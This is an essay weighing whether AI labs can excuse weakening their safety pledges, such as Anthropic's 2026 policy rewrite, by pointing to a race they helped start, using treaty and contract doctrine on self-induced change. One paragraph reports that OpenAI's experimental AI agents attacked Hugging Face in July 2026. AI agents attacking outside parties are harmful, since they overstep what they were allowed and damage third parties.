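# Self-induced change: can AI labs be excused by a race they helped start?

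## What is a self-induced change, and why does it matter for AI labs?

A self-induced change of circumstances is one that a party wholly or partly causes and then uses as its reason for not keeping a promise. The idea comes from treaty and contract law, which sometimes free a party from a promise because circumstances have changed since it was made, but limit this excuse when the party caused the change. The same issue now arises for AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Several labs have published safety pledges, and some have since loosened them, citing their competitors.

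Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is the clearest case. Its voluntary policy on catastrophic risk dates from 2023. The 2025 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* described "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and, as Semafor reported, dropped its pledge to pause development. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

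Suppose a lab in this position helped set the pace of the race, the competition among labs to build and release more capable models sooner than their rivals. It pledges to hold back dangerous models, then launches products that alarm its rivals into moving faster. Later it announces that the pledge has become unreasonable because everyone is hurrying. That may be true, but the lab helped make it true. We would need evidence to decide whether any real lab fits this pattern, and how much OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in 2022 did to start the race. Lawyers have long worked on the underlying question of principle, which is whether someone who helped cause a change can use it as an excuse.

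### Release and changed circumstances

Promises bind the parties that make them. Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969*, the main treaty about treaties, requires states to perform in good faith every treaty in force between them. *Release* frees a party from a promise, permanently or for a time, without any breach on its part. A party that breaks its promise without being released usually owes something to the other side.

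The easy way for a promisor to get release is to ask the promisee, the person who received the promise. A claim of *changed circumstances* is harder, because the promisor wants release on the basis of events after the promise, whether or not the promisee agrees. Hobbes, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) reproduces, held that whatever did not stop a man from promising should not count as an obstacle to performing. A lab that made its pledge in an already crowded field therefore cannot cite that competition as an excuse, and has to show that something has changed since.

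In 1966 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists, completed its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*. The accompanying commentary gives a practical reason for allowing release over the promisee's objection. A treaty can last for a long time and come to burden one party unduly. If the other party refuses to renegotiate and the law offers no way out, the burdened state may end up acting outside the law. The Commission called the doctrine a "safety-valve" and expected states to use it mostly to press an unwilling partner to renegotiate.

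An older explanation was that every long-term promise contains an unstated condition that it holds only while things stay roughly as they are. The Commission rejected this as a fiction, since most parties never think about the possibility of change. It also objected that each side could read an unwritten condition as it liked. Sidgwick had the same worry about private promises in *Methods of Ethics*. He thought that if all engagements lapse once material circumstances change, the duty to keep them becomes much less definite.

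That worry explains why lawyers keep the doctrine narrow. Circumstances in international life are always changing, the Commission wrote, and "it is easy to allege" that a change has made a treaty inapplicable. Usually no court has automatic power to check the allegation. So the drafters phrased the rule in the negative. A state may not invoke a change unless the change meets strict conditions, among them that it is fundamental and that the parties did not foresee it. National courts had been stricter. In the cases the Commission reviewed, judges often accepted the principle but always declined to apply it.

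The Commission also discussed whether a government could count its own change of policy as a change of circumstances. Some members wanted to exclude this expressly. Others thought it too strong to say that a policy change could never qualify, and gave the example of an alliance after a radical political realignment, though they agreed that a mere change of policy normally would not. Sidgwick made a similar distinction for individuals, between a change in the facts and a change only in the promisor's view of them. A lab that now thinks its old pledge was a bad idea may be right, but its change of mind does not show that circumstances changed.

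### When the promisor caused the change

Suppose a man promises to drive a friend to the airport on Saturday. If someone steals his car on Friday night, few people would blame him for failing to turn up. If he lent the car to his brother for the weekend, he still has no car, but the excuse is much less convincing because the change is self-induced, meaning he caused it himself.

The AI case is more complicated, because the lab's conduct leads to the result through other people's decisions. A closer parallel is a bakery that promises its neighbours not to start its noisy ovens before six in the morning, then advertises fresh bread at opening time. The bakery across the road loses customers and responds by baking at four. Soon the first bakery tells its neighbours that it can't keep to six o'clock without losing its trade. The advertising was legal, and the rival made its own decision and might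 have moved to four anyway. But the first bakery is asking its neighbours to put up with earlier noise because of a contest it helped provoke.

The first of two reasons to restrict release from a commitment in such cases is the general principle of law that a party cannot take advantage of its own wrong. The International Law Commission relied on this principle, citing the Permanent Court of International Justice in the *Factory at Chorzów* case of 1927. The principle applies only where a party has done something wrong, and on its face releasing a chatbot is no more a wrong than advertising bread.

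The second reason is that a promise is meant to bind the promisor, and it can't do that if he can escape by creating the conditions for his own release. Hobbes thought that nobody can be bound to himself alone, since whoever can bind can also release. A promisor who can change the circumstances at will is in nearly the same position. Because this reason does not depend on fault, it covers cases that the first does not, such as the man who lent out his car with the kindest of motives. Most of the disagreement between the legal rules stems from how much weight each reason deserves.

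### Excuse and justification

"We had to, because of the competition" can be a justification or an excuse. A promisor who offers a *justification* claims that not performing was the right thing to do. One who offers an *excuse* accepts that it was not, but claims they should still escape blame. Criminal lawyers use the same terms. As an example of justification, an EBSCO reference article describes a crew that throws cargo overboard in a storm to save the ship. Duress is an excuse. A man who drives a getaway car with a gun to his head has done something wrong, but under a pressure that few could resist.

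Labs tend to argue in the first way. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. This is the same kind of argument as the one for throwing the cargo overboard. Kaplan's remark to TIME could mean that pausing would do harm, or only that it would be a lot to ask of one company.

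Self-induced change weakens an excuse more than a justification. Someone who helped create the pressure is poorly placed to use it as an excuse, but responding to it may still be justified. For example, a captain who carelessly sailed into a storm should still save the ship, even if he has to throw cargo overboard, although the cargo's owners may hold him responsible for the loss.

Anthropic's argument fits awkwardly with changed circumstances in another way. Treaty law deals with a change that has occurred, but Anthropic was asking for leeway in advance. It wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

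### What kind of promise is a lab's pledge?

Most lab pledges barely count as promises in law. Treaties bind states, not companies. *Philosophy of Contract Law*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes the American Law Institute's definition of a contract as a promise for whose breach the law gives a remedy, or whose performance it recognises as a duty. A typical safety policy is a document on a company's website that the company wrote and can change on its own.

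Anthropic openly calls its policy a "voluntary framework" and a "living document". The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body. By July 2026 the company had published nine versions of the policy in under three years. When Anthropic (2026) announced the February rewrite, it described its new safety goals as "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

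A lab's pledge to "the public" also has no obvious promisee. An ordinary promise creates a duty to particular people, who can waive it, but nobody can waive a duty on behalf of the public. Sidgwick considered a related difficulty, the promise to someone who has died or is out of reach. He thought most people would try to do what the promisee would have wanted, but that the duty becomes very vague, because it is hard to tell from a person's wishes in one situation what they would be in another. A lab that says the public would surely prefer it to stay competitive is making a guess of this kind, and it has an interest in reaching that conclusion.

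The pledges still have some moral force. Philosophers disagree about whether a commitment must be made to someone to be binding. Kyle Fruh, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys, argues that oaths bind even when they are made to no one. Many people also understood Anthropic's pledge to pause as binding, although a footnote in the old policy let the company lower its safeguards if rivals did not match them. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out this footnote and argue that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the pledge was binding.

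Such reliance occasionally has legal effects. Open Casebook's *Promissory estoppel* describes an American doctrine that lets a court enforce a promise made without getting anything in return if the promisor should have expected people to act on it, somebody did, and injustice would otherwise follow. An employee who joined a lab because of its safety policy might try this argument. The hard part would be showing that it was reasonable to rely on a policy the lab had reserved the right to change.

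SB 53, a 2025 California law, has begun to fill part of the gap. A large developer that fails to comply with its own published safety framework now faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation (Morrison Foerster, 2025; California Legislature's analysis of the bill). But developers must review their frameworks every year and update them within 30 days of a material change, according to the National Law Review, so the law allows for revision. It penalizes a lab for departing from the current version but leaves it largely free to write a weaker one. The advocacy group ARI argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Anthropic handles its statutory duties in separate compliance documents, so it is doubtful that the penalties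 apply to the pledge it gave up.

Safety statements can also be challenged in court as misleading. California sued OpenAI under laws on unfair competition and public nuisance after the company's experimental AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges, among other things, that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and did not follow its own internal policies. The state did not ask the court to enforce OpenAI's assurances as promises.

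### Borrowing the rules

Treaty and contract rules do not bind the labs here, but they are still useful standards of judgment because their drafters faced the same problem. A party that stands to benefit claims that changed circumstances excuse it from a promise, and someone must decide whether the claim is justified. Treaty law fits especially well because its drafters assumed there might be no judge, which is roughly the labs' situation.

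The analogy is weakest on the power to amend. The International Law Commission remarked that its doctrine would "seldom or never" matter for treaties that a party can end by giving notice, since that party doesn't need it. On a strict view, a lab that can rewrite its policy on any day doesn't need the doctrine either. But labs have still offered competition as a reason to people who had taken them at their word, and that reason can be examined even if the labs had no legal duty to give it. The procedures also differ. Under the Commission's draft, a state that wanted to leave a treaty had to notify the others and, except in special urgency, give them at least three months to object, whereas Anthropic undertakes to publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect.

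Treaties and contracts are usually reciprocal, with each side giving something up, but a lab's rivals may have promised it nothing. If so, they break no agreement with it when they speed ahead. The labs also knew about competition from the start. Anthropic's early escape clause shows that the company had foreseen at least one version of the problem, which makes it harder to call the race a surprise.

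The law has no single rule on self-induced change. Treaty law bars a claimant from relying on a change that results from its own breach of an obligation (the breach test). In English contract law, the doctrine of frustration ends a contract when a later event makes performance impossible or radically different, but a claimant can lose merely because its own choice prevents performance (the choice test). In American contract law, the result depends on whether the claimant was at fault (the fault test). In international law, a state cannot rely on necessity, an emergency defence, if it contributed substantially to the situation (the contribution test).

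The bakery's claim would fare differently under each test. Advertising broke no obligation, so the breach test does not bar the claim. The claim fails the choice test because the bakery could still light its ovens at six and chooses not to. Under the fault test, the bakery has probably done nothing blameworthy, but it would also have to show that keeping its promise had become impracticable and not just expensive. Under the contribution test, the result depends on how much the advertising contributed to the rival's four o'clock start. A lab whose launch was lawful and broke no promise could likewise satisfy the treaty rule and fail the English one.

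## When does treaty law refuse release to a state that caused the change?

Under Article 62 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a state cannot claim release if it caused the change by breaching an obligation. A state that caused the change lawfully may still claim release, but it will usually lose because few claims meet the article's other conditions.

### The conditions for release

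When the International Law Commission debated the doctrine in 1963, its Yugoslav member, Milan Bartoš, mentioned a farming country that industrialises and then wants to leave its old trade treaties. Suppose the country has promised to admit a neighbour's machinery duty-free for fifty years, and the neighbour has promised to admit its grain. Twenty years later, the farming country has machine factories, and the imports are ruining them.

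The International Law Commission's commentary lists five conditions that the country has to meet. The change must concern circumstances that existed when the parties made the treaty, as the country's dependence on farming did. It must also be fundamental. A wholesale shift from farming to industry might qualify, but a few new workshops would not. The parties must not have foreseen the change, so the claim fails if the two governments discussed plans for industry when they signed.

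The fourth condition is that the old circumstances were "an essential basis of the consent of the parties". Both the farming country and its neighbour must have agreed to the treaty on the basis of the farms. Kulaga (2019), in *A Renaissance of the Doctrine of Rebus Sic Stantibus?*, points out a tension between this condition and the previous one. The more clearly a treaty shows that the parties depended on a circumstance, the more likely it is that they foresaw it might change.

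The last condition, that the change must radically transform the extent of the obligations that remain, is perhaps the hardest to meet. Our country has to admit the same machines on the same terms as before, so keeping its promise now harms it more but doesn't require it to do more. The International Court of Justice drew a similar distinction in the *Fisheries Jurisdiction* case of 1973. Iceland had agreed in 1961 that Britain could bring disputes over wider fishing limits to the Court, and later argued that new fishing techniques had changed the circumstances. The Court held that Iceland's obligation to accept its jurisdiction had not changed, whatever had happened to fishing.

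Even a state that meets all five conditions can fail. Article 62 excludes treaties that establish a boundary. Under Article 45, a state also loses its claim if, once it knows the facts, it agrees that the treaty remains in force or acquiesces by its conduct. The farming country could hardly invoke the change after importing machinery for ten years since its factories opened. If the claim succeeds, the state can end the treaty or suspend it. Schwelb (1969) records in *Fundamental Change of Circumstances* that delegates at the Vienna conference added the option to suspend in 1968, by 31 votes to 26.

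### The breach test

Article 62(2)(b) bars a state from relying on a change it caused if the change "is the result of a breach by the party invoking it". The breach can be of the treaty itself or of another international obligation that the state owed to a treaty party. The rule does not bar the farming country, because building factories broke no promise to its neighbour. The rule would apply if the country had used tariffs that the treaty prohibited to establish the factories.

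It also matters whom the state owed the obligation to. Suppose the country built its industry by copying a third country's patented designs, which breached a treaty that the neighbour never joined. The country didn't owe that obligation to the neighbour, so paragraph 2(b) does not bar the country's claim.

Paragraph 2(b) covers only changes that result from a breach, but it is easy to read the bar more broadly. Kulaga, for example, cites the paragraph after writing that the party invoking a change must not have caused it. The farming country's case depends entirely on that difference. So would the case of a lab that hurried its rivals with a product launch, although whether a particular launch broke a promise is a separate question of fact.

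Article 61 applies the same bar, in nearly the same words, to a state that claims it can no longer perform a treaty because something indispensable has disappeared. Sir Humphrey Waldock, the Commission member who prepared its drafts, repeated his predecessor's examples of a submerged island and a dried-up river. The bar probably rules out more self-induced cases under Article 61. A state that demolishes a lighthouse it promised to maintain breaches the treaty by the same act that makes performance impossible, whereas a state can change an economy or a market through many acts that no treaty prohibits.

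Under Article 48 of the Vienna Convention, a state can sometimes escape a treaty that it accepted by mistake, but not if it "contributed by its own conduct to the error", even if that conduct wasn't a breach. Because the drafters used this wider wording in Article 48, it is difficult to read "breach" in Articles 61 and 62 as shorthand for any contribution.

### The wider bar that the drafters dropped

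Waldock had originally proposed a stricter rule. His draft article, which the United Nations published in its yearbook for 1963, barred a party from relying on a change "caused, or substantially contributed to" by its own acts or omissions. He explained that he meant changes for which that party was largely responsible. Under this wording, which resembles the contribution test for necessity, the farming country would have lost.

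Two members of the Commission objected. Elias, from Nigeria, feared that the clause would bring into international law the theory of contributory negligence, which national courts already found difficult. Bartoš gave his farming country as a case where release should remain possible. Schwelb thought this second objection had more substance, and it does seem stronger. Under Waldock's clause, a country that had succeeded in developing would, for that reason, have stayed bound by bargains it made while poor.

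The Commission's 1963 draft contained no bar on self-induced change. Pakistan proposed one for changes that a party had "deliberately brought about or created", but Waldock reported that the suggestion attracted little comment. The breach test appeared in the final draft of 1966. At the Vienna conference in 1968, the Netherlands persuaded the delegates to add a matching clause on impossibility.

The drafters were presented with a rule that would have refused release even when a state's lawful conduct caused the change, and they did not adopt it. This is good evidence that treaty law does not refuse release to states in the position of Bartoš's farming country, but weaker evidence about a state that changes the circumstances on purpose to get out of a treaty. The members hardly discussed Pakistan's proposal, and the committee that settled the 1966 wording met in private.

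The Commission's explanation helps show why it settled on breach. It saw the bar as "simply an application" of the principle that a state may not profit from its own wrong, which it thought would apply to every ground for leaving a treaty even if the text did not mention it. It wrote the principle into this article because it saw a particular risk that a state might cause a fundamental change by breaking the treaty, perhaps through a series of breaches.

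The *Factory at Chorzów* case, which lawyers usually cite for the principle, also involved an unlawful act. In 1922 Poland took over a nitrate factory in Upper Silesia from its German owners. When Germany sought compensation before the Permanent Court of International Justice, Poland objected that the owners should have gone to a different tribunal. But they could not do so because Poland had taken the factory without following the procedure that a German-Polish convention required. The Court held in 1927 that a party cannot rely on the other side's failure to use a remedy if it prevented the other side from using it "by some illegal act".

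### Good faith and foresight

The duty to perform treaties in good faith might fill part of the gap. Kulaga counts it among the obligations whose breach triggers the bar. If that is right, a state that engineers a change to escape a treaty breaks the treaty by doing so, and paragraph 2(b) applies. That would cover most of what Pakistan wanted.

It would not cover much more. The farming country built its factories to become richer, and may not have considered its old trade treaty at all. The International Court of Justice also warned, in a 1988 case between Nicaragua and Honduras, that good faith does not in itself create an obligation where none would otherwise exist. A state that wants to use good faith against its treaty partner therefore has to show how the partner failed to perform the treaty in question honestly, and general unease about the partner's conduct is not enough. A lab that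 launched a product to win customers would be in much the same position as the farming country.

The requirement that the parties did not foresee the change also prevents some states from seeking release because of changes they caused. A government that signs a treaty while already planning to transform its economy can't later claim that the transformation was unforeseen. In 2019 Geoffrey Cox, Britain's attorney general, suggested that a fundamental change of circumstances might let Britain leave the proposed arrangements for the Irish border. Critics replied that Britain could not rely on a change it had in mind when it made the agreement. But the requirement concerns only what the parties foresaw when they made the treaty, so it doesn't exclude a state that forms its plans ten years later. It also excludes foreseen changes no matter who causes them.

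A third obstacle is the general reluctance to treat a change of policy as a change of circumstances. The Commission left that question slightly open, although several of its members objected. Roberto Ago of Italy said in 1963 that concluding treaties would be pointless if a party could leave whenever it adopted a new policy. At Vienna the Australian delegate argued that a change of government should never justify leaving a treaty unilaterally, and the Soviet delegate agreed that a mere change of government or internal policy was not enough.

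States have occasionally succeeded in invoking a change they caused themselves. In 2001 Poland invoked its own new constitution as a fundamental change affecting seven treaties on cultural and scientific cooperation, most of them with communist or formerly communist states. According to Kulaga, Cambodia and Mongolia accepted the claim, while Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Laos did not object. Only Cuba disagreed, and it thought its treaty had ended for other reasons. Poland had certainly caused the change, but it had broken no obligation by adopting a constitution. The agreements were also low-stakes, and the partners may not have wanted to keep them. Ecuador's constitutional court made a similar argument against an investment treaty with Chile, but the president eventually used the treaty's withdrawal clause instead.

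### The dams on the Danube

The International Court of Justice's *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997) is the leading judgment on this question. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty to build a joint system of dams, locks and power stations on the Danube. The main power station (720 megawatts) would stand at Gabčíkovo in Czechoslovakia, and a smaller one (158 megawatts) downstream at Nagymaros in Hungary. The treaty described the project as a "single and indivisible operational system of works" and divided the construction between the two states.

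The parties first planned to finish in 1991. In 1983 they agreed to postpone the work by four years, and in February 1989 they agreed to bring it forward by fifteen months. By that spring the dam at Gabčíkovo was 85 per cent complete, and little existed at Nagymaros beyond some dykes and a temporary dam to keep the building site dry. Public opposition was growing in Hungary, mostly over the environment. On 13 May 1989, about three months after agreeing to the faster schedule, the Hungarian government suspended work at Nagymaros, and it later abandoned the site.

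Czechoslovakia was left with an almost finished half of a joint project and decided to divert the Danube on its own territory, a plan known as Variant C. In May 1992 Hungary gave notice that it was ending the treaty. Czechoslovakia dammed the river that October. Slovakia took over the dispute when it became independent in 1993, and Slovakia and Hungary agreed to take it to the Court.

Hungary pleaded necessity to excuse its decision to stop work in 1989. The Court accepted that a state has an essential interest in its natural environment, but it found the dangers too uncertain or too distant to amount to a grave and imminent peril. Hungary also had other ways of dealing with them, such as treating the drinking water. The Court added that, even if there had been a state of necessity, Hungary could not have relied on it, because Hungary had helped to bring it about. Hungary had signed the treaty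 after many scientific studies, had asked in 1983 for the work to slow down, and had asked in 1989 for it to speed up, three months before stopping it. The signing and the requests were not breaches, so the bar on pleading necessity can reach lawful conduct, unlike the bar in Article 62.

The Court also held that necessity could not have ended the treaty. At most, it could have excused Hungary for not performing while the emergency lasted, so Hungary needed other grounds for its 1992 notice of termination.

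One of these was impossibility. Hungary argued that the treaty's essential object, a joint investment compatible with environmental protection, had permanently disappeared. The Court replied that the treaty let the parties adjust the project at any time by negotiation. It added that if joint operation had become impossible, this was because Hungary had not carried out most of the works it was responsible for. This second point applies the breach test directly, and the headnote of *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Judgment)* lists it separately as impossibility resulting from a breach by the party invoking it.

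Hungary pleaded changed circumstances, citing the political upheaval of 1989, the project's declining profitability, and advances in environmental knowledge and law. The Court found that the treaty's purpose was a joint investment in energy, navigation and flood control, and that the political conditions of 1977 were not linked closely enough to that purpose to be an essential basis of consent. It accepted that the project might have become less profitable, but not by enough to radically transform the parties' obligations. It also found that new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, since the treaty contained clauses that could accommodate it. The Court concluded that states may use the plea only in exceptional cases.

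Because the plea failed on these conditions, the Court did not need to decide whether Hungary had caused the changes itself. The Court did find that Hungary had helped to bring the situation about, but that finding concerned the separate plea of necessity, so it does not establish that treaty law bars self-induced change in general.

The dispute over Variant C, Czechoslovakia's diversion of the river, is the part of the case that most resembles a race. Hungary argued that the diversion was a serious breach, which entitled it to end the treaty. The Court agreed that damming the river was unlawful, but this had not yet happened when Hungary tried to end the treaty in May 1992. Czechoslovakia had also turned to Variant C because Hungary had stopped building. The Court quoted *Chorzów* and held that Hungary had damaged its own right to end the treaty. Hungary had provoked the other side and then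 cited the reaction as its reason for leaving, much as a lab might cite rivals it had alarmed. The Court held this against Hungary even though Czechoslovakia had made its own decision. However, Hungary's provocation was itself a breach of the treaty, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a lawful provocation would have the same effect.

The International Court of Justice held that the treaty was still in force and that both states had to keep negotiating in good faith. It also held that Hungary had no right to abandon the works and that Czechoslovakia had no right to put Variant C into operation.

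### When someone else caused the change

A party that did not cause the change can have more success in seeking release. In 1998, the European Court of Justice decided *Racke*, a dispute about duty on imported wine. Under a 1980 cooperation agreement, the European Community charged reduced duties on wine from Yugoslavia. In November 1991, with Yugoslavia at war and breaking up, the Community suspended these concessions. Racke, a German importer, received a bill for the full duty and argued that the suspension violated international law.

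The European Court upheld the suspension. It considered peace in Yugoslavia essential to the bargain, along with institutions able to carry out the agreement across the whole country. It did not require the Community to show that performance had become impossible, since there was little point in granting preferences to stimulate trade with a country that was breaking up. But the Court gave the Community some latitude, checking its assessment only for manifest errors. The Community had not started the war, so the judges had no self-induced change to consider.

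The Netherlands was in a similar position when it suspended a large aid treaty with Suriname, its former colony. In December 1982 Suriname's military rulers killed fifteen opponents. Within days, the Dutch government said that circumstances had fundamentally changed since the two countries made the treaty. Suriname answered that the aid was for economic development, and that its economic situation had not changed. No court ruled on the dispute, but Munnelly (1989) reports in *Rebus Redux* that the treaty was still suspended more than six years later and that the Dutch had paid no reparations. If Suriname had asked for release from a treaty because of its own killings, it would have faced the question of whether it had breached its obligations.

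### Public declarations by a single state

A lab's pledge has no other party, so its closest match in international law is a public promise that one state makes on its own. The main authority is the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, in which Australia and New Zealand sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. While the cases were pending, the French president and his ministers said in a series of public statements that these tests would end. The International Court of Justice held that the statements bound France, although nobody had given anything in return or formally accepted them, and that the Court therefore had nothing left to decide in either case.

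France had not set out any conditions for changing its mind, and the Court refused to read the undertaking as containing "an arbitrary power of reconsideration". The International Law Commission (2006) built on these judgments when it adopted ten guiding principles on unilateral declarations. A state can address such a declaration to the international community as a whole, as a lab addresses its pledge to the public. The declaration binds the state only if it shows the will to be bound and is clear and specific. If its scope is in doubt, it is read narrowly. In a 1986 case between Burkina Faso and Mali, the Court found no sign of such a will and so no obligation. If the principles applied to companies, a lab that called its policy voluntary and reserved the right to rewrite it would probably not be bound either.

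Principle 10 of the International Law Commission's *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* bars a state from arbitrarily revoking a binding declaration. It gives three factors for deciding whether a revocation is arbitrary. One is whether the declaration contains terms about revocation. Another is how far those owed the obligation have relied on it, a factor Article 62 doesn't mention. The last is how far there has been a fundamental change in circumstances.

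Principle 10 does not mention changes that the state caused itself, but the Commission's commentary says that a fundamental change must fall within the strict limits of Article 62, which include the breach test. A state therefore could not end its promise by relying on a change that resulted from its own breach, just as a treaty party could not. The position is less certain when the state's conduct was lawful, because the commentary treats the three factors as an open list. Suppose France had lawfully expanded its nuclear arsenal, alarmed a rival into doing the same, and then announced that the rival's build-up required new atmospheric tests. The breach test would not stop France from revoking its promise, but a court could still count France's part in the build-up as a reason for calling the revocation arbitrary.

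## When does contract law refuse release to a party that caused the change?

English contract law is stricter than treaty law about self-induced change, because a party can fail its choice test without having broken any obligation. The rule comes from a 1930s dispute about fishing boats, which a company lost even though it had done nothing improper.

### Five trawlers and three licences

In July 1932 a Canadian company, Maritime National Fish, agreed to hire the steam trawler *St Cuthbert* for another year at $590.97 a month. The ship could fish only with an otter trawl, a net that Canadian law allowed only with a licence from the fisheries minister. The company was also operating four other trawlers with the same gear. When it applied for licences in March 1933, the ministry offered to license three of the five ships and asked which ones. The company chose three of the other four. On 1 May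 it told the owners of the *St Cuthbert* that they could have their ship back.

The owners sued for the hire, and the company pleaded frustration. The trial judge accepted the plea because he mistakenly thought that the licensing law, which dated from 1929, had changed after the contract. The appeal judges in Nova Scotia reversed him. They held that the company had taken the risk of a refusal, because it had known about the licences when it renewed the hire, had obtained a 25 per cent reduction and had asked for no protective clause. Their second reason was that the company had chosen which ships to license.

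The Privy Council in London, hearing the final appeal, decided *Maritime National Fish v. Ocean Trawlers* (1935) on that choice alone. Lord Wright held that the company could have had a licence for the *St Cuthbert* by naming her, and that its reasons for preferring the other ships did not matter. The minister issued the licences, but "it was their hand that guided the hand of the Minister". The company therefore owed six months' hire, about $3,546.

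The government had created the shortage of licences, so Maritime National Fish, with five ships and three licences, could only choose which two ships to leave unlicensed. But it kept the benefit of all three licences and tried to pass part of the cost to the *St Cuthbert*'s owners, who were still able and willing to provide their ship.

### Two barges, one of them sunk

A carrier had a better excuse in *J. Lauritzen A.S. v. Wijsmuller B.V.* (1990), a Court of Appeal case known as *The Super Servant Two*. In July 1980 Wijsmuller agreed to carry a new drilling rig from Japan to the North Sea for its owner, Lauritzen. The contract let Wijsmuller use either of two large barges, *Super Servant One* or *Super Servant Two*. Wijsmuller planned to use *Super Servant Two* and scheduled the other barge for different customers. In January 1981 *Super Servant Two* sank in the Zaire River while unloading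 another rig. About two weeks later, Wijsmuller told Lauritzen that it would not carry Lauritzen's rig on either barge. The rig eventually travelled by a slower method, with a tug, and each side claimed its losses from the other.

No court had yet decided whether Wijsmuller's negligence had sunk the barge, so the judges considered both possibilities. Wijsmuller's plea of frustration failed even assuming it had not been negligent.

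The contract allowed either barge, so Wijsmuller could still have sent *Super Servant One* to Japan after *Super Servant Two* sank. It replied that doing so would have broken its contracts with other customers, and that it had acted reasonably in keeping them. The judges thought this made no difference. Frustration ends a contract automatically, at the moment of the event, whatever the parties would prefer. If a contract survives the event and fails only when one party chooses which customer's contract to perform, the party's choice has ended it. Lord Justice Bingham accepted that the sinking would have frustrated a contract that named only *Super Servant Two*, provided that Wijsmuller had not been negligent.

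Wijsmuller also argued that carelessness alone should not count against it, only a deliberate act or a breach of a legal duty to Lauritzen. The judges rejected this argument, which resembles the breach test in treaty law. Bingham adopted an earlier judge's view that a party cannot plead frustration if the event was "at all times within his control".

Clause 17 of the contract let Wijsmuller cancel for accidents at sea and similar events. The trial judge held that Wijsmuller could use the clause if it had not been negligent, and Lauritzen did not appeal against that ruling. Without negligence, Wijsmuller could therefore cancel under its own clause, although the general law gave it no release. The footnote about rivals in Anthropic's old policy was also an exception written in advance. Clause 17 was worded widely enough to cover accidents that Wijsmuller had negligently caused, but the Court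 of Appeal confined it to events that reasonable care could not have prevented. The judges also noted that nobody had dared to argue that Wijsmuller could cancel because of an event it had deliberately brought about.

### Is the choice test too harsh?

*Self-Induced Frustration and Force Majeure Clauses*, a maritime law journal note on the trial judge's ruling, warned about the ruling's effect on ordinary suppliers. If a supplier lost part of its stock through no fault of its own and had too little left for everyone, it would have to compensate the customers who went short, unless its contracts contained a suitable clause.

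Suppose a farmer promises two mills a hundred tonnes of wheat each from his two fields, and he may supply either mill from either field. If a flood destroys both fields, he owes nothing. If it destroys only one, he can supply one mill but must pay damages to the other. The smaller flood may leave him worse off, which is hard to defend if the doctrine is meant to do justice.

Critics can also distinguish the trawler case, because nothing in Lord Wright's account suggests that licensing the *St Cuthbert* would have forced the fishing company to break a promise to anyone else. Wijsmuller, by contrast, could not keep all its promises once the barge had sunk.

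The main defence of the rule is that a carrier decides how many contracts to take on. The customer can't see the carrier's order book and has no reason to bear the risk that it is full. In *Canary Wharf v European Medicines Agency*, a later case about an office lease, the High Court (2019) suggested that the appeal judges had reasoned this way. Wijsmuller could have kept spare capacity and chose not to, although it is not unreasonable for a company to want both of its barges fully booked. A carrier can also bargain for a clause, as Wijsmuller did. *The Construction of Force Majeure Clauses and Self-Induced Frustration*, a note on the appeal in the same journal, drew that practical lesson from the case.

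American sales law shows that courts can be less strict. Under section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a seller who loses part of its capacity may divide what remains among its customers in any fair and reasonable way. The criticism seems right for parties in Wijsmuller's position, but it helps an AI lab less. A lab that keeps its safety pledge may lose revenue and staff, but it usually has not promised anyone that it will stay ahead of its rivals. It is closer to the fishing company, which could have kept its promise by giving up something it wanted more.

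### Breach, delay and the innocent party

A party that causes the change by breaking its contract has an even weaker claim. During the Suez crisis of 1956, the charterers of the *Eugenia* sent the ship into the Suez Canal, breaching a clause that prohibited taking it into a war zone without the owners' consent. The canal closed with the ship inside. Lord Denning held that the charterers could not rely on the ship being trapped as grounds for release, because that was their own fault.

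The charterers then pointed out that they had not closed the canal, and that even if the *Eugenia* had waited outside, she would have had to sail round the Cape of Good Hope to reach India. Lord Denning considered this argument but found that the longer voyage, which would have taken 138 days instead of 108, was not a radically different venture. He in effect set aside the part of the problem the charterers had caused and asked whether the rest would have released them. The same method could be used for a lab that says its rivals would have sped up even without it.

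A party can also create the change by doing nothing. In *Paal Wilson and Co v Partenreederei Hannah Blumenthal*, which reached the House of Lords in 1983, the buyers and sellers of a ship had let an arbitration drift for years. The sellers argued that a fair hearing had become impossible and that this frustrated the agreement to arbitrate. Lord Brandon replied that frustration needs "some outside event or extraneous change of situation". Both sides had caused the delay, since they could have pressed on with the arbitration.

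The rule stops only the party that caused the change from relying on it. In *Shepherd v Jerrom*, a 1986 Court of Appeal case, an apprentice plumber went to borstal, a prison for young offenders, after a violent fight. His employer refused to take him back. He claimed unfair dismissal and argued that his sentence could not have frustrated the apprenticeship, because he had brought it on himself. The court rejected this argument. It held that the employer could rely on the sentence because it had done nothing to cause it, although the apprentice could not have relied on his own crime to escape the contract.

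A lab that helped start the AI race might therefore lose whatever excuse the race provides, while a lab that only responded to it could keep that excuse.

### Who has to prove it?

In the trawler case the company had told the ministry which ships it preferred, so nobody disputed who had made the choice. The cause is often less clear. In January 1937 the boiler of a chartered ship, the *Kingswood*, exploded off Port Pirie in Australia before it had loaded its cargo. The delay was long enough to frustrate the contract. Nobody could establish why the boiler had exploded, and the charterers argued that the owners had to prove they were not to blame.

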